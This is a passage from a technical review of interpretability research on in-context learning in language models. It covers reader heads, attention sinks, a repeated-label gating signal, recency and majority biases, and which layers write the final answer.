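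Different tasks used partly different heads. The overlap of correct heads between datasets ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (the same heads, equally often). Cho and colleagues conclude that some of these heads are specific to a task. The highest overlap was between two sets of two-class film reviews. But SST-5, which has five classes of film reviews, overlapped more with the question types in TREC (0.75) than with the two-class reviews in SST-2 (0.59). The number of classes may therefore matter as much as the subject, partly because it sets the threshold for a correct head.

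Cutting all attention from the final position to the labels lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by about ten points, as described earlier. In Falcon 7B, the same cut lowered accuracy by 5.92 points, slightly more than the 4.28 points the model lost without any demonstrations.

The effect reversed in prompts where the correct label never appeared. The demonstrations in these prompts misled the model, and Cho and colleagues improved its answers by stopping it from reading the labels.

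| Accuracy when the correct label is absent (%) | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 33.43 | 27.41 |
| The same, with attention to the labels cut | 56.38 | 56.67 |
| No demonstrations | 50.65 | 60.99 |

This is good causal evidence that the final position copies labels from the prompt, even when none of them is right. Most of the improvement came from cutting the top quarter of the layers. Cutting only the lower three quarters raised accuracy by just 5.40 points in Llama 3 8B and 9.28 in Falcon 7B. But in ordinary prompts, cutting the lower half of Llama 3 8B caused nearly all the drop in accuracy. This may be because the heads near the top copy whichever labels are present, while the more selective heads are lower down.

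### Blocking and training the match

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested whether induction heads also read the labels. They used a prefix-matching test like Olsson and colleagues' to select the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B (32 layers) and InternLM2-20B (48 layers). They then studied these heads on different tasks with the labels Foo and Bar.

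In one task, the model had to recognise four-letter sequences that repeat two letters, such as "X H X H". In another, it had to distinguish pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession).

One experimental condition removed the top 3% of heads. Another kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to the tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. At the final colon, this blocked attention to the labels, because they had followed the earlier colons. These are the results with ten demonstrations.

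| Model and task | Intact (%) | Heads removed (%) | Attention pattern blocked (%) | Random heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the heads' attention pattern caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, it caused a greater loss than removing them, perhaps because the heads then copied something misleading from elsewhere. These heads therefore matter mainly because of where they attend. However, the test doesn't isolate the matching step, because it blocked attention to both correct and incorrect labels.

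A high score for copying repeated text also doesn't reliably identify useful heads. Gao and Gao used a similar score to select sixteen heads in Llama-3.2-3B, and removing them raised the margin by about one nat.

In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) targeted the matching step more directly by training only the query and key matrices. For each head that already attended mainly to labels, the loss rose with attention from the final position to wrong labels and fell with attention to correct ones. They never scored the model's answers during training. After training on 512 prompts from a dataset, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 66.60% to 80.20%. The average also rose in the other eight models they tested.

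The value matrices did not change, so they must already have been able to copy the labels well enough. However, training could change the queries and keys in every layer, including the early layers that encode the texts, so better matching may not be the only cause. The model may also have learned each dataset's classes from the 512 examples instead of getting better at using demonstrations in general. Four models were less accurate than their untrained versions on datasets other than the one used for training. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 66.02% to 64.34%.

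### Reader heads

In Gao and Gao's experiments, the matching demonstrations did not always come last, which avoids the main weakness of the foo and bar prompts in Yu and Ananiadou's study. Gao and Gao found about ninety reader heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. These heads attend from the final position to labels of the matching class.

Replacing the outputs of twenty reader heads with averages lowered the margin by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95) on prompts that had not been used to select those heads. Doing the same to twenty random heads from the same layers raised the margin by 0.02 nats. Replacing the output of the most important reader head alone lowered it by only 0.09 nats.

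Patching measures how much of the information from the demonstrations passes through these heads. Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration's sentence, then inserted the twenty readers' outputs from the altered prompt into the original run.

| Model and labels | Effect of the whole change (nats) | Effect through twenty readers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rare words | −1.80 | −1.08 |
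| Qwen3-4B, symbols such as foo | −0.95 | −0.54 |
| SmolLM3-3B, rare words | −2.05 | −2.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B, symbols | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rare words | −1.92 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, symbols | −0.86 | −0.46 |

The readers account for about 60% of the effect in Qwen3-4B, about half in Llama-3.2-3B and all of it in SmolLM3-3B. The values above 100% in SmolLM3-3B mean that other parts of the model partly offset what the readers do. These results are the most direct evidence in these studies that the lookup connects a demonstration's class to the answer.

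Each reader matches only weakly. Its score for a label of the right class is typically 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher than for a label of the wrong class, so the right label gets 1.2 to 1.5 times as much attention. The scores of individual labels vary by about 0.5 nats, so a single reader often attends more to a wrong label than to a right one. This could also be why so many heads failed Cho and colleagues' test, since a head that favours the right class on average can still favour a wrong one in a particular prompt.

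Three of the twenty readers cannot replace the other seventeen, which must carry information that the three lack. Gao and Gao first thought that the model needs many readers because each can add only a little to the answer, in which case a few readers with stronger outputs should be able to replace the rest. Removing the seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with rare-word labels. When they also multiplied the outputs of the other three by four, the margin was still 0.46 nats lower than with all twenty, and multiplying by eight gave a larger drop than multiplying by four.

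The task doesn't require so many heads. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial version of it, and one or two reader heads in the last layer were enough. In the pretrained models, the number of heads that affect the answer also depends on the labels. Some heads in Qwen3-4B attend to matching labels the same way whether the label is "foo" or "animal", but they noticeably affect the answer only when the label is an ordinary word. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one.

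### Encoding the class of the test input

The readers can match classes only if the final position contains information about the test input's class. To find out where this information comes from, Gao and Gao replaced the test input to Qwen3-4B with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. They then took the activations at the final arrow in the altered prompt and patched them into the original run.

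| What they patched or kept fixed | Effect on the margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Whole test input changed | −1.33 |
| Attention outputs in layers 21 to 29 | −1.10 |
| Outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23 | −0.53 |
| The same two heads, with later queries fixed in layers 24 to 29 | −0.14 |
| The same two heads, with later queries fixed in layers 24 to 35 | −0.04 |

Head 10 in layer 22 and head 26 in layer 23 together account for 40% of the effect, while a random pair from the same layers accounts for less than 0.05 nats. Fixing the queries of later heads at their original values removes nearly all of the two heads' effect, so the class affects the answer by changing where later heads attend. The two-tower account predicts this result, which is better evidence than a correlation between attention and the answer.

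The two heads write the class at the final position along a direction almost at right angles to the one that encodes it at the label tokens (cosine 0.07). But 64% of what they write lies in the directions that the readers' query matrices use to match classes, against 4% for random directions. The toy example with +1 and −1 on both sides was therefore too simple. The final position and the label tokens encode the class differently, and the query and key matrices make the two codes comparable.

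These heads are specific to Qwen3-4B and perform only part of this step in that model. A later search found two more heads there that read the test input in a similar way. In SmolLM3-3B, the step is spread over more heads, and in Llama-3.2-3B it extends over layers 10 to 27 of 28.

### A formula for attention to matching labels

If readers compare classes and pass the scores through a softmax, a simple formula should predict how much attention the matching labels get together. The introduction to attention gave it as

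m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

As before, n of the N label tokens match the test input with a score of L, and the other label tokens score zero. S is the first token's score, and R covers all other positions.

With twelve demonstrations, six of them matching, and L = 2, R = 10 and S = 3, the matching labels contribute 6 × 7.39 = 44.3, the other labels 6, the remaining positions 10 and the first token 20.1. This gives m = 44.3/80.4, or about 0.55. If the twelve demonstrations covered six classes instead of two, only two would match, and m would fall to about 0.27.

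Gao and Gao fitted the constants separately for each head, using prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes. The fit can determine only L and the sum R + e^S, because R and S appear only in that sum. Gao and Gao then tested whether the same constants could predict attention in other prompts.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve demonstrations (used for fitting) | 127 of 140 heads within 0.1 | 124 of 125 heads within 0.1 |
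| One demonstration per class | Median error 0.07 | Median error 0.04 |
| Eighteen demonstrations | Median error 0.15 | Median error 0.13 |

The good fit in the first row is weak evidence because the formula has two free constants per head and only four conditions to match. Many of the heads also put only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching labels, so almost any small prediction would be within 0.1.

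The second row is a better test because Gao and Gao did not refit the constants. The formula did fairly well, coming within 0.1 for 69% of the heads in Qwen3-4B and 83% in Llama-3.2-3B.

The formula failed with eighteen demonstrations. Its median error was about twice the 0.07 limit that Gao and Gao had set in advance, and it predicted too much attention for 92% to 94% of the heads. In the worked example, going from six matching labels out of twelve to nine out of eighteen should raise m from 0.55 to 0.63. But one of Qwen3-4B's reader heads, head 11 in layer 29, gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so the average share per matching label fell from about 0.030 to 0.021.

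The formula also predicts that the first token's share of attention should fall as the number of labels grows, from 0.25 to 0.19 in the example. In the sharpest readers, that share stayed almost constant, at 0.42 to 0.45 in Llama-3.2-3B. These heads seem to give matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each matching label gets less as demonstrations are added. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this. The scores must change with the length of the prompt, since a softmax with constant scores would give more attention to a larger group of matching labels.

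## What makes the model ignore demonstrations or favour recent ones?

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied a label after every arrow or colon would usually be wrong. The lookup therefore needs a way to switch off. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that the reader heads stop reading labels by attending to the first token instead, and that this depends largely on whether any label has appeared twice in the prompt. When these heads do read labels, they favour some for reasons unrelated to the test input, such as how close a label is to the end of the prompt.

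### Why a head needs a default position

Ran-Milo proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) that some tasks cannot be done without an attention sink, because softmax weights add up to one. In the proof, a head has to output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the head put half of its attention on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, its output would be close to zero only if the value vectors of those tokens were close to zero, but then it could not output the right average at the trigger. So at other positions the head has to put almost all of its attention on a token it never needs to copy from, such as the first one.

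In a model with one attention layer, the first token's share of attention approaches 100% at every position except the trigger as the error shrinks. In a model with several layers, this must happen in at least one layer at some position. ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't force the weights to add up to one, can solve the same task without a sink. Small models that Ran-Milo trained on the task behaved as the proof predicts.

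Some heads in real models work similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on encyclopedia text.

Other researchers look for the cause in the first token's vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at around layer 2 of 32, the same layer at which that token's vector suddenly grows much longer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from this growth and not from softmax. The two accounts seem largely compatible, because the growth can explain how the first token attracts attention, while softmax explains why a head benefits from having such a token.

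Some attention sinks do pass on information, though. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink with similar attention patterns in models that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so heads that attended to them added almost nothing. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and passed the same information to many positions at once.

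Gao and Gao's results for Qwen3-4B suggest something between the two. The readers use the first token as a default, but what they copy from it still affects the answer. In prompts where no label repeated, setting the first token's value vector to zero in the readers' layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats, while doing the same to the second token changed almost nothing. Replacing the first token's value vector with the one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats.

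*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* contains a simple example of a sink in ICL. Cho and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a list of people with their professions. When they asked about Geoffrey Hinton and "Researcher" was among the labels, heads in layer 31 of 80 attended to the labels. When they asked about Michael Jordan and "Athlete" was not among them, most of that attention went to the first token. This example covers only one layer and one pair of prompts. The same study's accuracy results, described earlier, show that models often copy a wrong label when the right one is missing, so many heads evidently still attend to the labels in that case.

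### A signal that a label has repeated

With one demonstration per class, Gao and Gao's model gave the right label about 20% of the time. With two it did so 60% to 80% of the time, and with six, 96%. More demonstrations also provide more information about the classes, so these rates alone don't show that repetition matters. Gao and Gao therefore compared prompts that differ only in whether the labels repeat:

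```
Labels repeat                     No label repeats

The bread came warm -> foo        The bread came warm -> foo
A joy to watch -> bar             A joy to watch -> bar
A truly moving book -> bar        A truly moving book -> vex
The soup needed salt -> foo       The soup needed salt -> baz
The rice boiled over ->           The rice boiled over ->
```

When a prompt contained four different labels, Qwen3-4B continued with one of them only 10% of the time. The model can retrieve a label that appears just once, as long as other labels repeat somewhere in the prompt.

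Gao and Gao traced this to a signal they call the gate, which forms in three steps:

1. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 of 36 attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same label and record that it has repeated.
2. Heads in layers 20 to 23 attend evenly over the label tokens and write the pooled result at the final position.
3. This result changes the readers' queries so that the first token gets a lower score, which leaves more attention for the labels.

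At the final position in layer 23, a single direction in the residual stream separates the two kinds of prompt, with a value of about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. Removing the sixteen early heads lowered the value for repeated labels from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to −21, while removing sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The source of the other half is unknown. In a later test on new prompts, removing the same sixteen heads lowered the value only from about +18 to +13, so the size of their contribution is uncertain.

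The evidence for the third step comes from steering. Gao and Gao added the gate direction to the residual stream on prompts without repeated labels, at the strength the model itself uses. In three reader heads, the first token's score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. A random direction of the same length changed it by no more than 0.2 nats. The gap between matching and other labels widened by only 0.34 to 0.48 nats, so the gate mostly controls how much a head reads and has much less effect on which labels it reads.

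The earlier worked example shows how large an effect this can have. It had twelve demonstrations, six of them matching, with L = 2 and R = 10. With a first-token score of S = 3, the matching labels got 0.55 of the attention. Raising S to 5 increases e^S from 20.1 to 148.4:

m = 44.3 / (44.3 + 6 + 10 + 148.4) = 0.21

| First token's score | Matching labels | Other labels | First token | Everything else |
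|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gate open) | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5 (gate closed) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

Each matching label still gets 7.39 times as much attention as each non-matching label. The head separates the classes equally well in both rows, but in the second row it copies less than half as much from the labels. A change of 2 nats is at the lower end of the range Gao and Gao measured in the three readers.

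### How much the gate affects the answer

Gao and Gao repeated the steering test in four sizes of Qwen3, fitting a new direction for each. The table gives the change in the margin, in nats.

| Intervention | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate direction added, no label repeats | +1.75 | +0.95 | +0.25 | +1.11 |
| The same at double strength | +1.96 | +1.71 | +0.78 | +1.10 |
| Random direction added | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
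| Gate direction removed, labels repeat | −1.35 | −0.69 | −0.72 | −1.07 |

The weakest result is in the 4B model, the most closely studied one, where the 95% interval for the first row runs from −0.14 to +0.62. Removing the direction worked at every model size. The margin compares only two labels, so a higher margin doesn't show that the model would now answer with a label instead of some other word.

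Only part of the effect follows the route in the three steps. In another test on Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao removed the early repeat-detecting heads and then added the gate direction, which raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they cancelled the direction in the queries of twenty readers, the gain fell to 0.43. With the direction added at double strength, the same cancellation reduced the gain from 0.90 to 0.61. So a quarter to a third of the effect passes through those queries, and Gao and Gao could not identify the route of the rest.

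The gate is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered with a label in 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Adding the gate direction still raised the margin by 0.64 nats in Llama and 0.53 in SmolLM3-3B. Cancelling it in the readers' queries removed some of the gain in both models.

The link between the repeat-detecting heads and the answer replicated less well. Removing these heads raised SmolLM3's margin by 0.90 nats, the opposite of what the account predicts. It lowered Llama's by 0.39, but Gao and Gao think the heads in both models also carry other information, and they consider the link established only in Qwen3-4B. Even there, removing the heads lowered the margin by only 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels. There is therefore much better evidence that a signal at the final position can increase or decrease reading than there is about where the signal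 comes from.

### Training a model that needs a gate

To learn why a gate would develop, Gao and Gao trained small four-layer transformers, like the one described earlier, on three kinds of data. In the first, half of the prompts had repeated labels and half did not, but the demonstrations always predicted the answer. In the second, labels always repeated. In the third, prompts without repeated labels had a random answer not among the demonstrated labels, so copying a label in those prompts was always a mistake.

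Models formed a gate only when trained on the third kind of data. Those trained on the first two kinds had margins of about 9 to 11 nats whether or not labels repeated. With the third kind, four of five runs learned the task, and their margins were 8.7 to 9.1 nats when labels repeated and 1.8 to 2.3 nats when they didn't.

The lower margin alone is unsurprising, since these models had learned that the demonstrations were useless in such prompts. Steering gives better evidence for a gate. In one run, pushing the vector at the final position towards "no repeats" lowered the margin from 9.0 to 1.1, and pushing it towards "repeats" in other prompts raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0. In two other runs, only one of the two pushes had a clear effect, and in the fourth run both had little effect. In the models trained on the other data, the same pushes changed the margin by less than 0.1 nats.

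Pretraining on ordinary text might penalise needless copying in a similar way. The experiment can't show that it does, but the order in which these abilities appear is consistent with it. OLMo-2 1B, whose developers released versions saved during training, could copy a repeated label in the earliest version tested. The first three versions also answered with a label in 60% to 73% of prompts where no label repeated, while the last three did so in only 3% to 17%. Each figure comes from only thirty prompts.

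### Majority labels and recent labels

When the readers are active, the choice and order of the demonstrations can still change the answer. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B on reversing short strings of letters, using four demonstrations from a pool of six. There are 360 ways to choose and order them. At least one of these prompts gave the right answer for 98.5% of the strings, but all 360 did for only 4.5%.

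In classification, models are known to favour the label that appears most often in the prompt (majority bias) and labels near the end (recency bias).

Majority bias follows from the way heads add up attention. Gao and Gao found that a typical reader gives a matching label at most 1.5 times the attention it gives a wrong one, so two wrong labels together can outweigh one right label. Cho and colleagues point out that many heads barely distinguish the classes, and that these heads copy each label roughly in proportion to how often it appears.

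Yu and Ananiadou tested this by removing one of the two "foo" demonstrations from prompts where "foo" was the right answer. In the heads that promote each label, total attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. They then gave extra weight to what these heads copy from the rarer label. This reduced the effect of the imbalance on accuracy by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J, or 22% on average. The extra weight made the bias worse in one of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and left more than half of the bias in eight of the other nine.

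Yu and Ananiadou argue that recency bias arises because positional embeddings, which tell the model where each token is, raise the attention scores of later labels. When they moved the matching demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning, the twelve in-context heads attended less to the matching labels. Removing the positional part of these heads' attention scores shifted attention back towards the earlier labels.

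Yu and Ananiadou also measured how much accuracy varied across four orders of the demonstrations. With the positional part removed, the standard deviation of accuracy fell by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. The variation in attention fell more, by 40.1% and 37.7%, which suggests that order also affects the answer in other ways. They suspect that earlier layers encode the text differently depending on its position.

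Cho and colleagues found such a difference in Llama 3 70B. They put the same film review after different numbers of demonstrations and compared its encodings at layer 24. The encodings were more similar when the positions were closer, even for two different reviews. The test input's encoding should therefore be most similar to those of the last demonstrations, which would make their labels look like better matches. Cho and colleagues did not test whether removing this similarity would reduce the bias.

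One proposed explanation for recency bias is that heads in very early layers attend to separators such as colons and line breaks, which gives each token a rough count of the separators before it. Removing the line breaks, colons and template words together lowered accuracy on film reviews from 91.60% to 50.98%, about the level of guessing. This shows that the model needs some structure in the prompt, but not that counting separators causes recency bias.

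### Heads that suppress the latest label

Gao and Gao found a recency bias in Qwen3-4B's readers as well. With twelve demonstrations, a reader's score for the last label is 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than for the first, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention. This difference is larger than a typical reader's preference for the right class, so a wrong label at the end of the prompt can draw more attention than a right one at the beginning.

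Yet the model's answers show no such bias on average, because other heads counteract it. Gao and Gao identified 24 of these heads, which they call brakes, in layers 22 to 34. The brakes lower the score of the most recent label, and without them the model favoured whichever label came last.

Removing them also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. The readers usually favour the right label, so heads that oppose what the readers copy will often oppose the right label too. These heads make the model treat the demonstrations more evenly, but they also reduce the margin. The balance is imperfect, since reordering the demonstrations still changes the margin by more than one nat in half of the prompts.

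Llama-3.2-3B has a similar group of heads. Removing 24 of its heads raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for removing random heads, although removing any single head changed it by no more than 0.12. In SmolLM3-3B, three heads account for most of the order effect.

It isn't clear how training produces these heads. Gao and Gao predicted that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations, where recency bias lowers accuracy, would strengthen them, but it did not. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after fine-tuning on prompts with few demonstrations. Both kinds of fine-tuning roughly tripled the effect of removing the readers.

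### The first demonstration

Pham and colleagues found that the first demonstration also has a special role. They put five demonstrations in all 120 possible orders and compared the vectors at the final position in the last layer. Prompts with the same first or last demonstration had similar vectors, and sharing the first usually had a larger effect. This held for several models and for both classification and reasoning tasks.

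They attribute the first demonstration's influence to the causal mask, which lets every later token draw on the first one but stops the first from drawing on later ones. They proved that in an idealised transformer, all the vectors in a prompt eventually converge to a point that depends only on the first token. They also trained small transformers with and without the mask, and the first tokens had an unusually large influence only when the mask was present. The influence of the last tokens depended on both the mask and the type of positional encoding.

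The proof's explanation is limited because it concerns the first token rather than the first demonstration. If every demonstration began with "Review:", every order would have the same first token, so the proof would imply the same result for all of them. In a real model, much of the attention to the first token may also just be a head's default behaviour. In the first 40 of Qwen-2.5-72B's 80 layers, the first token received 80% to 90% of the final position's attention.

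### How the explanations fit together

The explanations of recency bias are mostly compatible. Positional embeddings and position-dependent encodings can both raise a reader's score for late labels, and the suppressing heads then offset some of the result. Yu and Ananiadou's experiment supports this, since part of the order effect remained after they removed the positional part of the attention score. But the three studies used different models, so the relative size of each effect is unknown. Because of the suppressing heads, attention to labels can also be misleading on its own. Qwen3-4B favours recent labels much less than its readers' attention patterns would suggest.

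Pham and colleagues' result is also consistent with recency bias. Sharing a first demonstration can make two prompts' final vectors similar without making the model prefer that demonstration's label.

Order effects have several causes, so changing one part of the model is unlikely to eliminate them completely. Cho and colleagues recommend calibration, which estimates the model's preference for each label without a real test input and then corrects for it. This can remove a constant preference for one label, but using the same correction for every test input will miss any bias that varies between inputs.

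Pham and colleagues instead search for a better prompt. Their method tries each of the six available demonstrations in first place, fills the other three places at random, and keeps the prompt that gives the most confident prediction. This table gives the average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | Random prompt (%) | Best of all 360 prompts by confidence (%) | Best of six by confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
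| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 40.2 | 43.9 | 45.9 |
| Phi-2 | 58.3 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 85.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 |

Trying six prompts worked about as well as trying all 360, but this may not be because the first demonstration varied. Picking the prompt that makes the model most confident from six completely random ones might work nearly as well, so the two methods would need to be compared.

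## Is the answer read out in the final layer?

No, although late layers may write most of the output scores. What happens before that depends on the task:

- **Arbitrary labels:** The final position collects the label from the prompt in the middle and upper layers. In Qwen3-4B, attention heads in the last six layers then write most of the scores.
- **Ordinary labels:** The final position also reads the label tokens, but in Llama 3 8B the reading that matters happens mostly in the lower half of the model.
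- **Translation and code:** Some models stop needing the demonstrations around the midpoint, but they need the test input for much longer.
- **Simple operations on letters and lists:** The model first works out which task the demonstrations show, and the answer becomes decodable only in later layers.

"Reading out" an answer can mean three things: the final position attends to the label tokens, an answer becomes decodable from that position's residual stream, or a component adds to the output scores. These events can happen many layers apart. Wang and colleagues measured attention to the labels and counted the second half of GPT2-XL's layers as "deep", so their results are not specific to the last layer.

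### When the answer becomes decodable

In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) translated the residual stream at the final position into token scores at each layer, much as Yu and Ananiadou had done with the vectors of a single head. They used Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, and each prompt contained 16 film reviews with arbitrary labels, such as random digits.

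The correct label's score was close to zero before layer 18. At layer 19 the label jumped to near the top of the vocabulary ranking, and its score kept rising until the last layer. The accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's vectors) rose from about layer 16 and peaked at layer 20. The last twelve layers therefore raised the label's score but did not make the label easier for the probe to identify.

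The review's sentiment appeared in earlier layers than its label. Sun and colleagues found the directions in which the vectors varied most across prompts and translated them into words. In layers 14 to 21, these words included "negative", "harsh" and "unhappy", although the labels in the prompts were digits. From layer 22, number words such as "zero" and "three" replaced them. Adding the "negative" direction at layer 15 raised the score of the label for negative reviews and lowered that of the other label, so this direction affects the answer.

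The heads that connect the class to the label were mostly in layers 18 and 19, and they attended to the label tokens. When Sun and colleagues swapped the attention weights of the two labels in the twenty most important heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 11%. Random swaps left it at about 99%. In this model, attention to the labels and the jump in decodability happen at almost the same depth, well before the last layer.

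They also concluded that attention heads after layer 21 have little effect on the answer. However, their test could miss heads that copy the label itself. They changed each head's output along a direction that represents the class, and heads that copy the label may not use that direction.

### Which components write the scores

Gao and Gao calculated how much each component contributes to the margin in the last step. Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

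margin = (w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_l) / ρ

Here e is the starting vector of the token at the final position, a_i is the output of head i, and m_l is the output of the feed-forward block in layer l. The vector w points in the direction that favours the correct label over the other one, and ρ is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector. Each term, divided by ρ, is one component's direct contribution.

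In Qwen3-4B, the total differed from the model's own margin by only 0.045 nats on average. The table shows the contributions in prompts with twelve demonstrations and how they changed when Gao and Gao altered the prompt to favour the other class.

| Component of Qwen3-4B (layers 0 to 35) | Contribution (nats) | Change in the altered prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21 to 29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
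| Attention, layers 30 to 35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late feed-forward blocks | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The small differences from the totals come from the remaining components and rounding. Attention in the last six layers writes almost all of the margin, while layers 21 to 29, which contain the reader heads, write little of it directly.

The readers can still be the source of the answer, because this method counts only the final addition to the scores. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, both starting at zero, and only the first affects the scores. A reader in layer 25 records the label by adding 2 to the second number, and a head in layer 32 copies the second number into the first. The head then has a direct contribution of 2, and the reader has none. But without the reader, the head would copy a zero and contribute nothing.

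Gao and Gao call the late heads that do this copiers, but the copiers don't necessarily depend entirely on the readers. In one prompt they traced through Qwen3-4B, the heads that wrote most at the final position in layers 29 to 34 attended to the first token and to the matching labels. So attention to the labels may continue almost to the end of the model.

### Three routes from the readers to the output

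To find out how the readers affect the scores, Gao and Gao patched the twenty readers' outputs again, but kept the inputs to later components at their original values so that the patch could not change those components' outputs.

| Model and labels | Effect of patching the readers (nats) | Late attention inputs fixed | Late attention and feed-forward inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rare words | −1.08 | −0.81 | −0.39 |
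| Qwen3-4B, symbols | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| SmolLM3-3B, rare words | −2.16 | −1.38 | −0.79 |
| SmolLM3-3B, symbols | −1.52 | −1.24 | −0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rare words | −0.86 | −1.02 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, symbols | −0.46 | −0.61 | −0.52 |

"Late" means layers 30 to 35 of 36 in Qwen and SmolLM3, and layers 22 to 27 of 28 in Llama, counting from zero.

In Qwen3-4B, a quarter to a third of the readers' effect passes through late attention heads and 30% to 39% through late feed-forward blocks. The remaining third or so goes straight to the scores. These shares partly depend on which inputs the test fixes first. If a signal passes through a late attention head and then a feed-forward block, fixing the attention inputs first assigns the whole path to attention.

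The two tests seem to give conflicting results for the feed-forward blocks. In the table of direct contributions, the blocks oppose the change in the answer, but here they pass on part of it. Some of the conflict may come from the prompts, which had twelve demonstrations in the first test and six in the second. The blocks could also pass on part of the readers' signal while pushing against the answer for other reasons. Gao and Gao think the blocks favour whichever label has appeared most often.

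Llama's readers do not need a late relay. Fixing the later inputs slightly increased the readers' effect instead of reducing it. One possible reason is that Llama's readers span layers 14 to 27, almost to the end of the model, so some of them have few or no layers left to pass through. Qwen's readers are mostly in layers 21 to 29, which leaves six layers after them. ICL therefore does not require the copier stage, although some models have one.

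### The limit on a single head

No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the margin. Gao and Gao express the limit on a head's contribution as

contribution ≤ m · ‖Δ‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

where m is the head's total attention on the labels and Δ is the difference between what it would write for one label and for the other. The bars denote the length of a vector. Even a head that puts all its attention on the right label (m = 1) cannot contribute more than the size of its output allows. The formula doesn't say how large that output will be, so the figure of 0.2 nats is a measurement that could differ in other models.

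At 0.2 nats per head, a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts takes at least four, because one head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. Qwen uses many more than this minimum. Fourteen heads account for half of the change in the altered prompt, and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, eight heads account for half and 45 account for 80%.

This explains why the model needs several heads to write an answer, but not why it needs about ninety readers. The limit applies only to direct contributions, and readers also act through later components, which could amplify a single reader's signal. In the earlier test, three amplified readers failed to replace the other seventeen, which also suggests that output size is not the only reason.

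Another test gave weak evidence that the limit matters. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven copiers with the largest direct contributions would lower the 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. Direct contributions add up exactly in an intact model, but they don't reliably predict the effect of removing components, because the remaining components' outputs can change in response.

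### When a model stops needing the demonstrations

The results for translation are very different. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models five example translations and then blocked attention to them from a chosen layer onwards. If the model still translates well, the positions that remain visible must already hold enough information about the task. The prompts marked the text and its translation only with "Q:" and "A:", which do not name the languages.

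| Model | Total layers | Task | Layer after which attention to the examples adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | English to French | 14 to 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | French to English | About 13 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | English and French | 15 to 20 |
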